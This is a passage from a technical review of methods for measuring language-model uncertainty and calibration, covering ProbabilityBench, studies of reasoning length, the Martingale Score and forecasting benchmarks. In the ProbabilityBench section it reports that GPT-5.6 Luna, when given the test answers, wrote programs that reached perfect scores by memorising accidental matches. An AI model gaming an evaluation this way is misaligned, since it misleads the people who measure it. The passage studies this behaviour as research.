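
### Methods that use more than the answers

The proof by Tomov and colleagues covers only measures calculated from the answers to the original question. Other methods change the question, show the model a possible answer or look inside the network, so the proof does not rule them out.

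#### Clarifying the question

Hou and colleagues' 2024 method, clarification ensembling, has a model write several clarified versions of a question and answer each one. It then calculates

ambiguity = entropy of all the answers together − average entropy for each clarified version

For *The Office*, the answers together have an entropy of 1 bit. If the model always says 2013 for the American series and 2003 for the British one, the answers to each version have zero entropy, so all the doubt comes from ambiguity. For the painter, rewording the question leaves the answers evenly split, so the ambiguity is 1 − 1 = 0 and the method attributes the doubt to missing knowledge. The method can therefore separate an ambiguous question from an unknown fact. But the calculation for the Civil War question is the same as for the painter, so the method misclassifies an open question as an unknown fact.

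In September 2026, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argued that the method should not generate answers to the clarified questions at all. They prove three results:

- If each interpretation has one definite answer and no two share an answer, the spread of answers equals the spread of interpretations. Generating the answers then adds cost but no information.
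- If the model gives the same answers under every interpretation, the measured ambiguity is zero even when the question is ambiguous. This would happen if the model knew only the American date and gave it for both series.
- If two clarifications mean the same thing but the model answers them differently, the measured ambiguity is above zero even when the question is clear.

Their alternative has the model list possible clarifications, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. In an optional step, the model estimates how likely each interpretation is, since a question about the face on the ten-dollar bill probably concerns the American bill. Across tests with general questions, images and database queries, their best version detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. It also used 4 to 26 times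 fewer output tokens.

The method takes much less computation, but 0.633 is still not far above chance. It also works only if the model thinks of the other interpretations. If the model never considers the British series, it will find no ambiguity with or without answers. Some ambiguities also don't matter to the user. Nahum and colleagues point out that "the tallest building in the world" may be the same building whether you measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. They want to detect this ambiguity because it could matter later in the conversation, but asking about it immediately would often waste the user's time.

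#### Suggesting an answer

Yadkori and colleagues designed iterative prompting, also in 2024, for questions with several valid answers. They reasoned that a suggestion in the prompt is less likely to change a model's answer if the model has learned the facts. If the prompt adds that one answer to the Civil War question is "the Parliamentarians", a model that has learned both factions should still name each about half the time. If adding "Bruges" to the question about the painter raises the probability of that answer from 50% to 80%, the model probably had not learned the answer.

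This assumes that models respond to suggestions only when they lack knowledge. Tomov and colleagues consider that unrealistic, citing research on what models do when a prompt contradicts what they have learned. A model may accept a false suggestion about a fact it has learned, or keep its guess when the prompt suggests a different answer. In their experiments, iterative prompting did little better than semantic entropy on questions with several answers, and sometimes did slightly worse.

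#### Predicting two answers at once

Johnson and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict pairs of answers to the same question. The three boxes of coins from the discussion of entropy show why a second answer helps. Someone draws one coin and tosses it twice. If θ is the coin's chance of heads, the probability of two heads is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

| Box | Chance of heads | Chance of two heads | Variance of θ |
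|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coins biased 90% one way or the other | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Double-headed or double-tailed coins | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The forecast for two heads differs between the boxes, and any excess over 0.5² = 0.25 is the variance in θ, which comes from not knowing which coin was drawn. Seeing the first toss helps a forecaster predict the second only if they don't already know the coin.

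Suitable training data is hard to find because the two answers must be independent once the question and the facts are fixed, like two tosses of one coin. Several doctors' separate opinions on a scan might qualify, but two websites that copied the same birthplace would not. Two answers also reveal only the average and variance of θ, so they don't show, for example, whether a few coins are heavily biased or many are slightly biased.

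#### Probing the network

Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) train a probe on a small model's activations to predict where a larger model would be confident about the next token. If the small model is unsure and the probe predicts that the larger one would be confident, the small model probably lacks knowledge. If the probe predicts that the larger model would be unsure too, the method attributes the doubt to chance. It would therefore put the painter's birthplace in the same category as a coin toss if the larger model were also unsure of it.

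Other probes are trained to detect ambiguity directly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, used GPT-4o to make clear medical questions vague, for instance by omitting important clinical details. They then trained linear probes on four open models to tell the two versions apart before the model answered. The probes' AUROC was on average 49% higher than that of the comparison methods. Using the probe to determine when to ask for clarification raised answer accuracy by an average of 9.48% over the baselines.

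These results are much better than those for the probes in Tomov and colleagues' study, but the tasks were different. Those probes had to estimate how far a model's answers were from the true distribution, which depends on facts outside the model, whereas whether a question is missing a detail is usually apparent from its text. The medical probe may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of vague writing, so questions written by patients would be a stronger test.

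### Are these methods only clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make a broader objection in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. They argue that most uncertainty measures group a model's outputs without checking any of them against external facts. Semantic entropy does this explicitly. Other methods build a graph of how similar the answers are and estimate the number of groups in it. If a model repeats the same false answer 30 times, all of these measures indicate high confidence.

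Chen and colleagues also found that the measures disagree about which questions are uncertain. They had Qwen2.5-32B answer a set of science questions and listed the 10% that each measure rated most uncertain. They compared the list for semantic entropy with the list for P(true), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. Of all the questions on either list, only 8% were on both. This means the lists shared about 15% of their questions, while two random lists would share about 10%.

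They class P(true) as clustering too, which is less convincing because P(true) examines one answer at a time and involves no groups of answers. Their evidence is a plot of the model's hidden states in which high and low values of P(true) are well separated. But any quantity that the network encodes clearly could produce such a plot, including a reliable judgment of whether an answer is correct.

Chen and colleagues discuss the argument that agreement among answers is a good enough guide to correctness. The theory in *The Illusion of Certainty* supports this for questions with a single answer. Suppose a model puts at least 99% on one answer for 70% of the questions, and its average logarithmic penalty over all questions is 0.3 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Each confident error adds a penalty of at least −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 nats. If a share f of the confident answers is wrong, these errors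 contribute at least 0.7 × f × 4.6 nats to the average. This can't exceed 0.3, so f is at most about 9%.

Agreement can therefore be evidence of correctness even though nobody checked the individual answers. Chen and colleagues would respond that the average hides the errors that matter most. The calculation allows 9% of the confident answers to be wrong, and semantic entropy cannot identify which ones. They recommend measuring how many confident errors a method catches when limited to a few false alarms, and testing it first on code or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This would expose the weakness they describe, but it would not show whether a model can recognise chance, because the answer to a mathematics problem isn't random.

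### ProbabilityBench

Testing whether a model recognises chance requires knowing the true probability in each case. Real data rarely provide this. For example, we can see whether a company defaulted on its debts, but not whether its risk of defaulting was 10% or 40%. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) deals with this by simulating the cases.

#### How the simulated worlds work

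Each simulated world has a set of hidden states with known probabilities and a fixed rule that determines the outcome from the state. The model reads a short memo that describes only part of the state. The exact probability of the outcome is then

total probability of states that fit the memo and produce the outcome ÷ total probability of all states that fit the memo

One world concerns an AI worker that may be leaking a secret letter. Every report it files has a name containing 16 random letters. Half the time, the worker replaces one of them with the secret letter, at a position that depends on the type of report. Suppose the memo says that the secret letter is between a and h, and the letter at the relevant position is in that range. This would always happen if the worker were leaking, and would happen by accident 8 times in 26 if it were not. The probability of a leak is therefore

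1 ÷ (1 + 8/26) = 26/34 ≈ 0.765

The memo does not reveal the rule about positions, so the model has to work it out from examples.

In the other two worlds, a journal accepts or rejects a paper and a company pays or defaults on its debts. Each outcome depends on eight factors, such as the soundness of a paper's argument or how easily a company can borrow, and on a random adjustment that never appears in the memo. In all three worlds, the memos also include eight irrelevant details, such as the number of tables in a paper. Fixed templates turn the facts into sentences, so the wording neither adds nor removes information about the outcome.

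Each world has three levels of difficulty, and the harder levels hide more information. For the loans, even a perfect forecaster who had to predict "default" or "no default" would be wrong in 2.6% of cases at the easiest level, 10.8% at the middle level and 16.7% at the hardest.

#### Why the score is KL divergence

With the true probability p\* available, Dai and colleagues can compare it with the model's stated probability q in every case:

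KL(p\* ‖ q) = p\* log(p\*/q) + (1 − p\*) log((1 − p\*)/(1 − q))

KL divergence leaves out the part of the penalty that comes from chance, which the Brier score and the full logarithmic penalty include. If the true chance of a leak is 0.765, a forecast of 0.765 scores 0 whether or not there was a leak, while a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.08 nats.

KL divergence also penalises a forecaster that is calibrated but uninformative, like the one who gives a 30% chance of rain every day. The journal accepts 24.1% of papers overall. Giving every paper that chance would result in a KL divergence of about 0.36 nats at the middle level of difficulty, going by the entropies in Dai and colleagues' paper.

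#### What the models achieved

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models at the middle level. Eight were decision models, which return a probability directly, and eight were ordinary generative models. Each model received 25 example memos with their outcomes, then had to give a probability for each of the 900 new memos in each world.

GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest for leaks and loans. Decision models were usually better value, with 10 of the 14 results that no other model beat on both price and accuracy. Perplexity Decider was the cheapest in every world. Gemini 3.8 Flash has no score for leaks because a content filter blocked 16 of its replies.

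The researchers also gave two of the models different numbers of examples. For peer review, the decision model Jev improved from 0.248 nats with no examples to 0.203 with 50. GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model, worsened from 0.199 to 0.411, which is worse than always predicting 24.1%. Both models improved with more examples in the loan world, but Luna's results varied considerably between sets of examples.

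Another experiment shows that a model can find the pattern in the data and still ignore the remaining uncertainty. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna 50 examples and had it write a program to predict the outcomes. At the easiest level of the leak world, where the memo names the secret letter, one program used the right rule about positions and made the best possible decision in all 500 test cases. But it gave every match a 100% chance of being a leak. The correct figure was 26/27, or about 96%, because a random letter sometimes matches by accident. The instructions asked for the highest possible accuracy, and accounting for the other 4% would not have improved it.

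When the researchers also gave Luna the test answers, some of its programs scored 100%. One did so by storing the names of eleven reports that matched by accident. That program's expected accuracy under the true probabilities was 96.2%, below the 98.2% that was possible without the answers. A perfect score on partly random outcomes can therefore be a sign of cheating.

The simulated worlds can also test methods that learn from repeated answers, such as predicting pairs. Dai and colleagues drew several outcomes for each case to estimate the distribution of true probabilities. With few outcomes per case, the estimates matched the observed outcomes well but the true probabilities much less closely. For instance, if every case has a 50% chance, two draws will agree half the time, which could look like a mixture of certain and uncertain cases. Drawing more outcomes per case reduced the problem.

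#### Recognising chance without examples

A low KL divergence shows that a model was about as uncertain as it should have been in each case, but not that it could identify the source of its uncertainty. At the middle level, the peer-review memos leave out how novel the paper is. A perfect forecaster would be wrong 9.1% of the time, or 7.5% without the random adjustment, so most of the unavoidable error comes from missing information that an editor could look up. The models gave one probability covering both sources, and Dai and colleagues did not test whether the models could tell which doubts more information would remove.

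The examples also make the task easier by letting a model estimate the amount of chance from the outcomes of similar papers. Someone asking a chatbot a question rarely supplies 25 solved cases. The tests without examples are closer to that situation, but only Jev and Luna took them. Their peer-review scores of 0.248 and 0.199 were better than the 0.36 for always giving the overall acceptance rate. But a model can get such a score by knowing roughly how journals work, since the simulation gives most weight to qualities that real reviewers also value.

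## What longer reasoning does to a model's confidence

ProbabilityBench scored the forecasts models gave after they finished reasoning. Confidence can also change during reasoning. For example, reasoning may raise a model's confidence from a sensible 55% to 90%, or lower it from a careless 95% when the model finds another possible answer.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues found that long chains of thought improve calibration (*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, 2025). But Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth found that larger thinking budgets make a model overconfident (*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, 2025). The two teams used different models and tasks, and measured different things.

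### Evidence that reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. For Qwen3, the comparison was the same model with its thinking turned off. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets tested factual recall, and the other four were multiple-choice tests in mathematics and other subjects. After reasoning, the model picked one of ten confidence labels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

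The researchers report that the reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC together in 33 of 36 comparisons, but their full tables support only 32. The tables also give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 on all six sets, so one model's results may have replaced the other's. Neither problem changes the overall direction of the results.

Greater accuracy does not explain the gain in calibration. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57.0% correctly and its ordinary counterpart 64.0%, yet GLM-Z1 had the lower expected calibration error (0.209 against 0.246). The ordinary models overused the highest confidence labels. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5 chose 80–90% or 90–100% for more than four-fifths of its answers.

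The reasoning models still did poorly on NonambigQA, the harder factual set. R1-Distill-Qwen got 49.1% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.241, only slightly better than the 0.250 it would have scored by giving every answer 49% confidence. GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep scored worse than they would have by giving every answer a confidence equal to their own average accuracy.

#### Following confidence through the chain

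To see when the improvement happened, Yoon and colleagues cut each chain of thought at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer at each point. They used factual questions because accuracy on these changes little as the model reasons. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily along the chain, except for Qwen3's ECE. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA they had their best Brier scores before writing any reasoning.

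This design compares the same questions at every length, so differences in difficulty cannot produce the trend. But a model trained to think before answering may give poor confidence figures when interrupted at the start, because it has had little practice answering that early. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from later interruptions being less disruptive.

The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains to find out which parts mattered. They had GPT-4.1 delete or rewrite passages, then asked R1-Distill-Qwen again for its answer and confidence.

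| Chain of thought | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No chain at all | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Accuracy in all the edited versions stayed within about one percentage point of the original. Once the alternatives were removed, calibration was hardly better than with no chain. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from considering alternatives. The result also fits a narrower explanation. The edited chain kept only passages that supported the final answer, so the model was given one-sided evidence with no indication that it had been selected. Under either explanation, a chain that argues for only one answer is a poor basis for confidence.

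Ordinary models could copy the useful behaviour. All three models tested became better calibrated when their prompts included three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. GLM-4's expected calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait" to the reasoning models' finished chains and let them continue for further rounds, but this did not reliably improve their Brier scores. The evidence supports letting a reasoning model finish its own chain, but not extending it beyond that point.

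### Evidence that reasoning adds overconfidence

Lacombe and colleagues asked models to judge how firmly scientific claims are established. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many of the findings in its reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The models saw 300 statements from these reports without their labels and had to supply them. Another test used 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has graded by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

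The researchers varied the thinking budget of only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On the climate statements, its overconfidence rose from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% at 384 tokens. On the cancer list, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to a peak of 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget. With 300 statements, sampling error alone is nearly three points on each figure, so the early gain may be chance, though the later fall is less likely to be.

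The quoted rises in overconfidence occurred within the first 2% of the range of budgets, so they mainly show the effect of starting to think, rather than of thinking for a very long time. Lacombe and colleagues also used "overconfidence" to mean rating a claim as better established than the experts did, and did not measure the model's confidence in its own ratings. If the IPCC gives a statement medium confidence and the model labels it "high" while putting only a 40% chance on that label being correct, the researchers would count the model as overconfident, although its confidence in its answer might be perfectly calibrated.

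Their finding still matters to users, because someone who asks how sure scientists are about a claim would get an exaggerated answer. Looking the rating up also works better than thinking longer. With a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right climate label 88.3% of the time. But the IPCC prints the labels in its public reports, so a search may have found the label itself as well as evidence for it.

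*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models' confidence in their own answers more directly. It covers four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered questions from five standard sets, including graduate-level science and short factual questions. They often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They also became more overconfident as reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high, especially on the questions they got wrong.

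A model's average confidence on wrong answers can rise with effort even if it does not become more confident in any of them, because the set of wrong answers changes. Suppose a model gets 40 questions wrong at low effort, 20 of them at 60% confidence and 20 at 95%, for an average of 77.5%. If high effort corrects the answers at 60% and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises to 95%. Evaluations should compare confidence with accuracy over all the questions, or compare confidence across effort levels on the questions that the model gets wrong at every level.

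Mei and colleagues also had models use a second pass of reasoning to look for flaws in their chain of thought and give a new confidence figure for the original answer. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Together with the edited chains in Yoon and colleagues' study, this suggests that what a model does with extra tokens matters more than how many it uses, though the Claude result shows that self-criticism does not always help.

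### The lock-in model

One proposed reason for rising overconfidence is that a model commits to an answer early and then spends its reasoning defending it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn this into a simple model with three steps:

1. The model picks an initial hypothesis from the question alone.
2. It writes each further token in light of that hypothesis and the text so far, which makes supporting text more likely than contrary text.
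3. It reads its confidence off the finished chain, and a more consistent chain produces a higher figure.

On these assumptions, confidence rises as reasoning gets longer, but accuracy stays where it was when the model picked its hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right on 60% of questions and average confidence rises from 70% to 95%, overconfidence grows from 10 percentage points to 35. The paper presents this account as an idealisation and acknowledges that real models can switch hypotheses partway through.

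Their experiment, from June 2026, used Llama 3.1 8B and 47 questions with tempting wrong answers. The researchers varied how much the model reasoned by changing the prompt, from asking for a direct answer to asking it to explore several approaches and check its work. One question was whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. The model answered "yes" with full confidence, both without reasoning and after a few sentences of it.

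| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

Hiremath and Hiremath base their account on the ECE figures in the last column, which show the worst calibration after light reasoning. But those figures and the reported gaps cannot both be right. ECE averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, so it cannot be smaller than the overall gap. A model that is overconfident by 49.3 points must have an ECE of at least 0.493, but the reported value is 0.044.

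The accuracy and confidence figures suggest the opposite of the paper's title. Confidence was already close to its maximum before any reasoning and rose by only about three points, while accuracy rose by 28 points, so the gap between them halved. The rise in accuracy also means that early commitment did not determine most of the answers.

Even that reading is tentative, because only 574 of 1,368 replies contained a usable answer and confidence figure, and the authors point out that an unsure model may be more likely to give an unusable reply. They also tested the larger Llama 3.3 70B only without reasoning, so the results don't show how its confidence changes with longer reasoning.

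#### A stopping rule based on the gap

The same paper proposes a rule called CABStop for ending a chain before overconfidence sets in. At regular intervals, the system asks the model for its answer and confidence. It also estimates the chance that the answer is right, for example by sampling five separate continuations and taking the share that agree. It stops when

stated confidence − estimated chance of being right > δ

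where the authors suggest 0.10 for δ. If the model states 95% and three of the five continuations agree with its answer, the difference is 0.35 and reasoning ends.

Hiremath and Hiremath have not tested the rule, and they describe two ways it could fail. If all five continuations agree on the same wrong answer, the difference is small and the rule does not detect the error. Their proof that the rule is optimal also assumes that confidence never falls as reasoning continues, though in practice it fluctuates.

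Their own data suggest a more basic problem. Llama 3.1 8B was overconfident by more than 0.10 on average at every level of reasoning. With a good estimate of accuracy, the rule would usually stop at its first check, even where further reasoning could correct the answer, and return the inflated confidence that triggered the stop. A disagreement between 95% and three out of five is a good reason to lower the stated confidence, but whether to stop depends on how much the next stretch of reasoning is likely to improve the answer.

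### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Questions | What varied | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Six open models of about 32 billion parameters | Facts, mathematics and other subjects | Reasoning or ordinary model; point at which the chain is cut | Better calibration, but no reliable gain from forced extension |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Experts' ratings of scientific claims | Budget of 0 to 24,576 tokens | Ratings further above the experts' |
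| Mei and colleagues | Reasoning models of early 2025 | Five standard sets | Low, medium or high effort | More overconfidence |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Llama 3.1 8B | 47 trick questions | Wording of the prompt | Overconfidence gap halved |

Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures. Lacombe and colleagues' result concerns ratings of evidence, so it does not contradict an improvement in ECE. Yoon and colleagues' results do conflict directly with Mei and colleagues', but one group compared no reasoning with a model's usual chain, while the other compared low effort with high effort. Calibration could improve when a model starts reasoning and get worse as its effort increases further. The finding that "Wait" added nothing is consistent with this, but none of these four studies followed the same large model across the whole range with a sound measure of calibration.

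How researchers ask for confidence also makes a large difference. Yoon and colleagues repeated their factual tests but let models write any number instead of choosing one of the ten labels. The table gives ECE on NonambigQA, listing the ordinary model before the reasoning model in each pair.

| Models | Ten labels | Any number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 / R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.297 / 0.195 | 0.374 / 0.380 |
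| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | 0.246 / 0.209 | 0.217 / 0.306 |
| EXAONE 3.5 / EXAONE-Deep | 0.302 / 0.288 | 0.357 / 0.330 |
| Qwen3, thinking off / on | 0.403 / 0.226 | 0.379 / 0.380 |

When the models could give any number as their confidence, the reasoning model's advantage in ECE vanished or reversed in three of the four pairs. Its AUROC was still higher in all four, so reasoning continued to help the models rank their answers. Mei and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 100, which may partly explain why their models looked worse.

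The effect of reasoning on calibration depends partly on whether reasoning makes answers more accurate. On trick questions, it raised accuracy enough to narrow a very wide gap between confidence and accuracy. It mostly doesn't help a model recall an IPCC label or the obscure facts that Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for. But this explanation is incomplete, because reasoning improved calibration on TriviaQA while hardly changing accuracy. A model that tries to recall a reformer of ancient Athens may not find a better answer by considering Solon and Pericles as well as Cleisthenes, but how easily it can rule them out is some evidence of how reliable its memory is.

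Model size also seems to matter, since the advantage of reasoning models over ordinary ones grew with size in Yoon and colleagues' tests. But size alone can't explain the disagreement, because Mei and colleagues found rising overconfidence in leading commercial models.

Finally, models write longer chains for harder questions, which can make length look harmful when it is not. Suppose a model uses 500 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right at 95% confidence, but uses 5,000 on hard ones and gets 50% right at 80% confidence. Sorting its answers by length would show perfect calibration for short chains and a 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy for long ones. But if the model had stopped at 500 tokens on the hard questions, it might have been 30% right at 90% confidence, a 60-point gap, so the longer reasoning would have halved the gap. Comparing long and short answers from ordinary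 use would have this problem. All four studies in the first table avoid it by testing the same questions at different lengths or effort levels.

### The Martingale Score

If a model mainly defends its first view as it reasons, a pattern called lock-in, a belief that starts high will tend to rise and one that starts low will tend to fall. Researchers can test for this without knowing the right answers. A coherent reasoner cannot expect such a change in advance, because its expected future belief must equal its current one (the martingale property).

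He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure the pattern by fitting a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief + error

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. It should be about zero for a coherent reasoner. A slope of 0.1 means that a belief starting at 70% moves up by 4 points more, on average, than one starting at 30%. He et al. call a positive slope "belief entrenchment".

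The study tested six models in three areas: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions posted on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and conference decisions on whether to accept research papers. The models reasoned step by step, and the slopes below are per step. The rows for single models come from runs without a special system prompt.

| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper decisions |
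|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| Average, all models and prompts | 0.037 | 0.103 | 0.086 |

Across models, areas and prompts, 51 of the 54 slopes for step-by-step reasoning were positive. The effect of a single step is small but can add up. If the average forecasting slope applied at each of ten steps, beliefs that started 40 points apart would end about 58 points apart.

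Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong made little difference. Across all settings, the average slope was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 when the prompt told models to argue only for what they already believed. Having two copies of a model debate worked better, and none of the 18 forecasting slopes from debates differed reliably from zero. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest entrenchment once He and colleagues adjusted for area, prompt and method. It is also the only one of the six models trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning, but one model is too few to show that the training caused the lower entrenchment.

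#### Does a positive slope mean entrenchment?

A positive slope could also come from an underconfident first answer. Suppose half of a set of events have an 80% chance of happening and the other half have a 20% chance. A model first says 65% and 35%, then reasons further and says 80% and 20%. Its high estimates rose by 15 points and its low estimates fell by 15, so the slope is 1.0, which is extreme. But the reasoning made underconfident forecasts perfectly calibrated. The model could have predicted these changes, so it did violate the martingale property, but the error was in its first answers.

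Separating the two explanations requires knowing the outcomes. Brier scores should improve between the first belief and the last if the reasoning corrects underconfident first answers, but not if it entrenches them. Across their forecasting experiments, He and colleagues found that settings with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. A slope of zero went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and a slope of 0.04 went with a Brier score above 0.25. But they also found a small tendency for individual beliefs to move towards the truth as the models reasoned, so some of the positive slope may come from useful correction. They did not establish the link with accuracy for paper decisions, and ChangeMyView has no right answers to check.

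Errors in measuring belief distort the slope as well. If a measurement puts the first belief too high by chance, the belief will appear to fall afterwards, and if it puts it too low, the belief will appear to rise. For a reasoner who satisfies the martingale property, independent errors produce a slope of

−(variance of the errors) ÷ (variance of the measured first beliefs)

If true first beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the errors in measuring them have a standard deviation of 0.05, the errors alone would produce a slope of −0.0025 ÷ 0.0425, or about −0.06. Noise of this kind could hide a real slope of 0.06. It cannot explain positive slopes, and it makes the mostly positive results more striking. It might explain some of the negative slopes from debates.

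A different error could push the slope upwards. He and colleagues did not ask the models for their beliefs. GPT-4o acted as a judge, reading all the steps of a chain together and estimating a probability after each one. The instructions told it to use only the current and earlier steps, but it could see how the chain ended. Suppose the judge moved each first estimate a fifth of the way towards the final belief. If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the reasoner satisfies the martingale property, the measured slope would be

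(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.01) ÷ (0.04 + 0.0004) ≈ 0.04

That is about the average slope for forecasting. The researchers checked the judge's estimates, which correlated well with those of two people and three other models (0.72 to 0.88). But this agreement wouldn't reveal the problem if every judge saw the whole chain. A better test would hide each later step until the judge had recorded its estimate. It would take a larger error of this kind to produce the higher slopes for opinions and paper decisions, so those slopes are stronger evidence of a real effect.

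The score also misses some violations. If reasoning raised every belief by 10 percentage points, the rise would be predictable, but the slope would be zero. The constant β₀ would be 0.10, so researchers should report it along with the slope.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a clear case of doubt that reasoning cannot remove. A model can improve a forecast by recalling how often similar events have happened or by noticing a deadline in the question. After that, the event is still in the future, and further thought gives the model no reason to move its forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

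*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, Nel's set of 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. The questions all resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Nel told each model to be calibrated and asked for an answer, followed by a probability that the answer was "yes". Nel concludes that extended reasoning worsens calibration, based mainly on GPT-5.2, which was run at its highest reasoning setting and had the worst expected calibration error (ECE).

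The answers suggest a simpler reason for that result. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once. It probably misread the instruction and reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave. If so, "no, 90%" meant a 10% chance of "yes" but was scored as a 90% chance of "yes".

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence in own answer | Gap | Reported ECE | "No" answers | "Yes" put below 50% |
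|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 0.120 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 0.284 | 204 | 42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 0.298 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 0.395 | 231 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 0.297 | 228 | 117 |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction nearly every time. The other models' ECE and Brier scores therefore reflect misreading of the question as well as poor calibration. Average confidence in the model's own answer avoids most of this problem, because it counts both "no, 90%" and a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". On that measure GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst. Its reported Brier score of 0.433 also looks far too high, since a forecaster who was right 65.3% of the time and always claimed 80.1% confidence would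 score about 0.25.

The models were still overconfident. When their stated confidence was above 90%, they were wrong between 14.7% and 32.4% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, slightly better than the 0.24 from predicting a 40% chance of "yes", the overall rate, for every question.

KalshiBench cannot show that reasoning caused the overconfidence, because Nel did not test any model at two reasoning lengths. GPT-5.2 used about two million tokens and Claude Opus 4.5 about 224,000, but they also differ in training, maker and, apparently, how they interpreted the prompt. Nel suggests that long reasoning chains reinforce an initial view. That fits the positive slopes He and colleagues found, although the slopes for forecasting were the smallest among the three areas.

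Low accuracy in a forecasting category does not necessarily show poor calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 4 of 11 cryptocurrency questions right, but its Brier score on them was 0.240, slightly better than always saying 50%. It must have kept most of its wrong forecasts close to 50%. In the "Mentions" category, it got 10 of 19 right but scored 0.357, which means it was confidently wrong several times. These samples are tiny, but a good forecaster should stay near 50% on a volatile price.

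The newest models in these studies date from late 2025. Dai and colleagues tested 2026 models on ProbabilityBench, but they compared models and numbers of examples rather than reasoning lengths. To isolate the effect of length on forecasts, an experiment would have to ask one model the same unresolved questions at several reasoning budgets, record how many tokens it used, and ask separately for its answer and the probability that the answer is right. It would also need the model's first forecast, since comparing Brier scores before and after reasoning is the only way to tell useful correction from entrenchment.

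## Recognising questions that cannot be answered

An unanswerable question has no single answer that the model could justify from what it knows and can find out. Researchers therefore cannot score a response to it the way they score a forecast once the event has happened. Experiments on such questions usually record whether the model abstains.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. It gives six reasons for abstaining. The last column of the table below adds the step that would remove each doubt.

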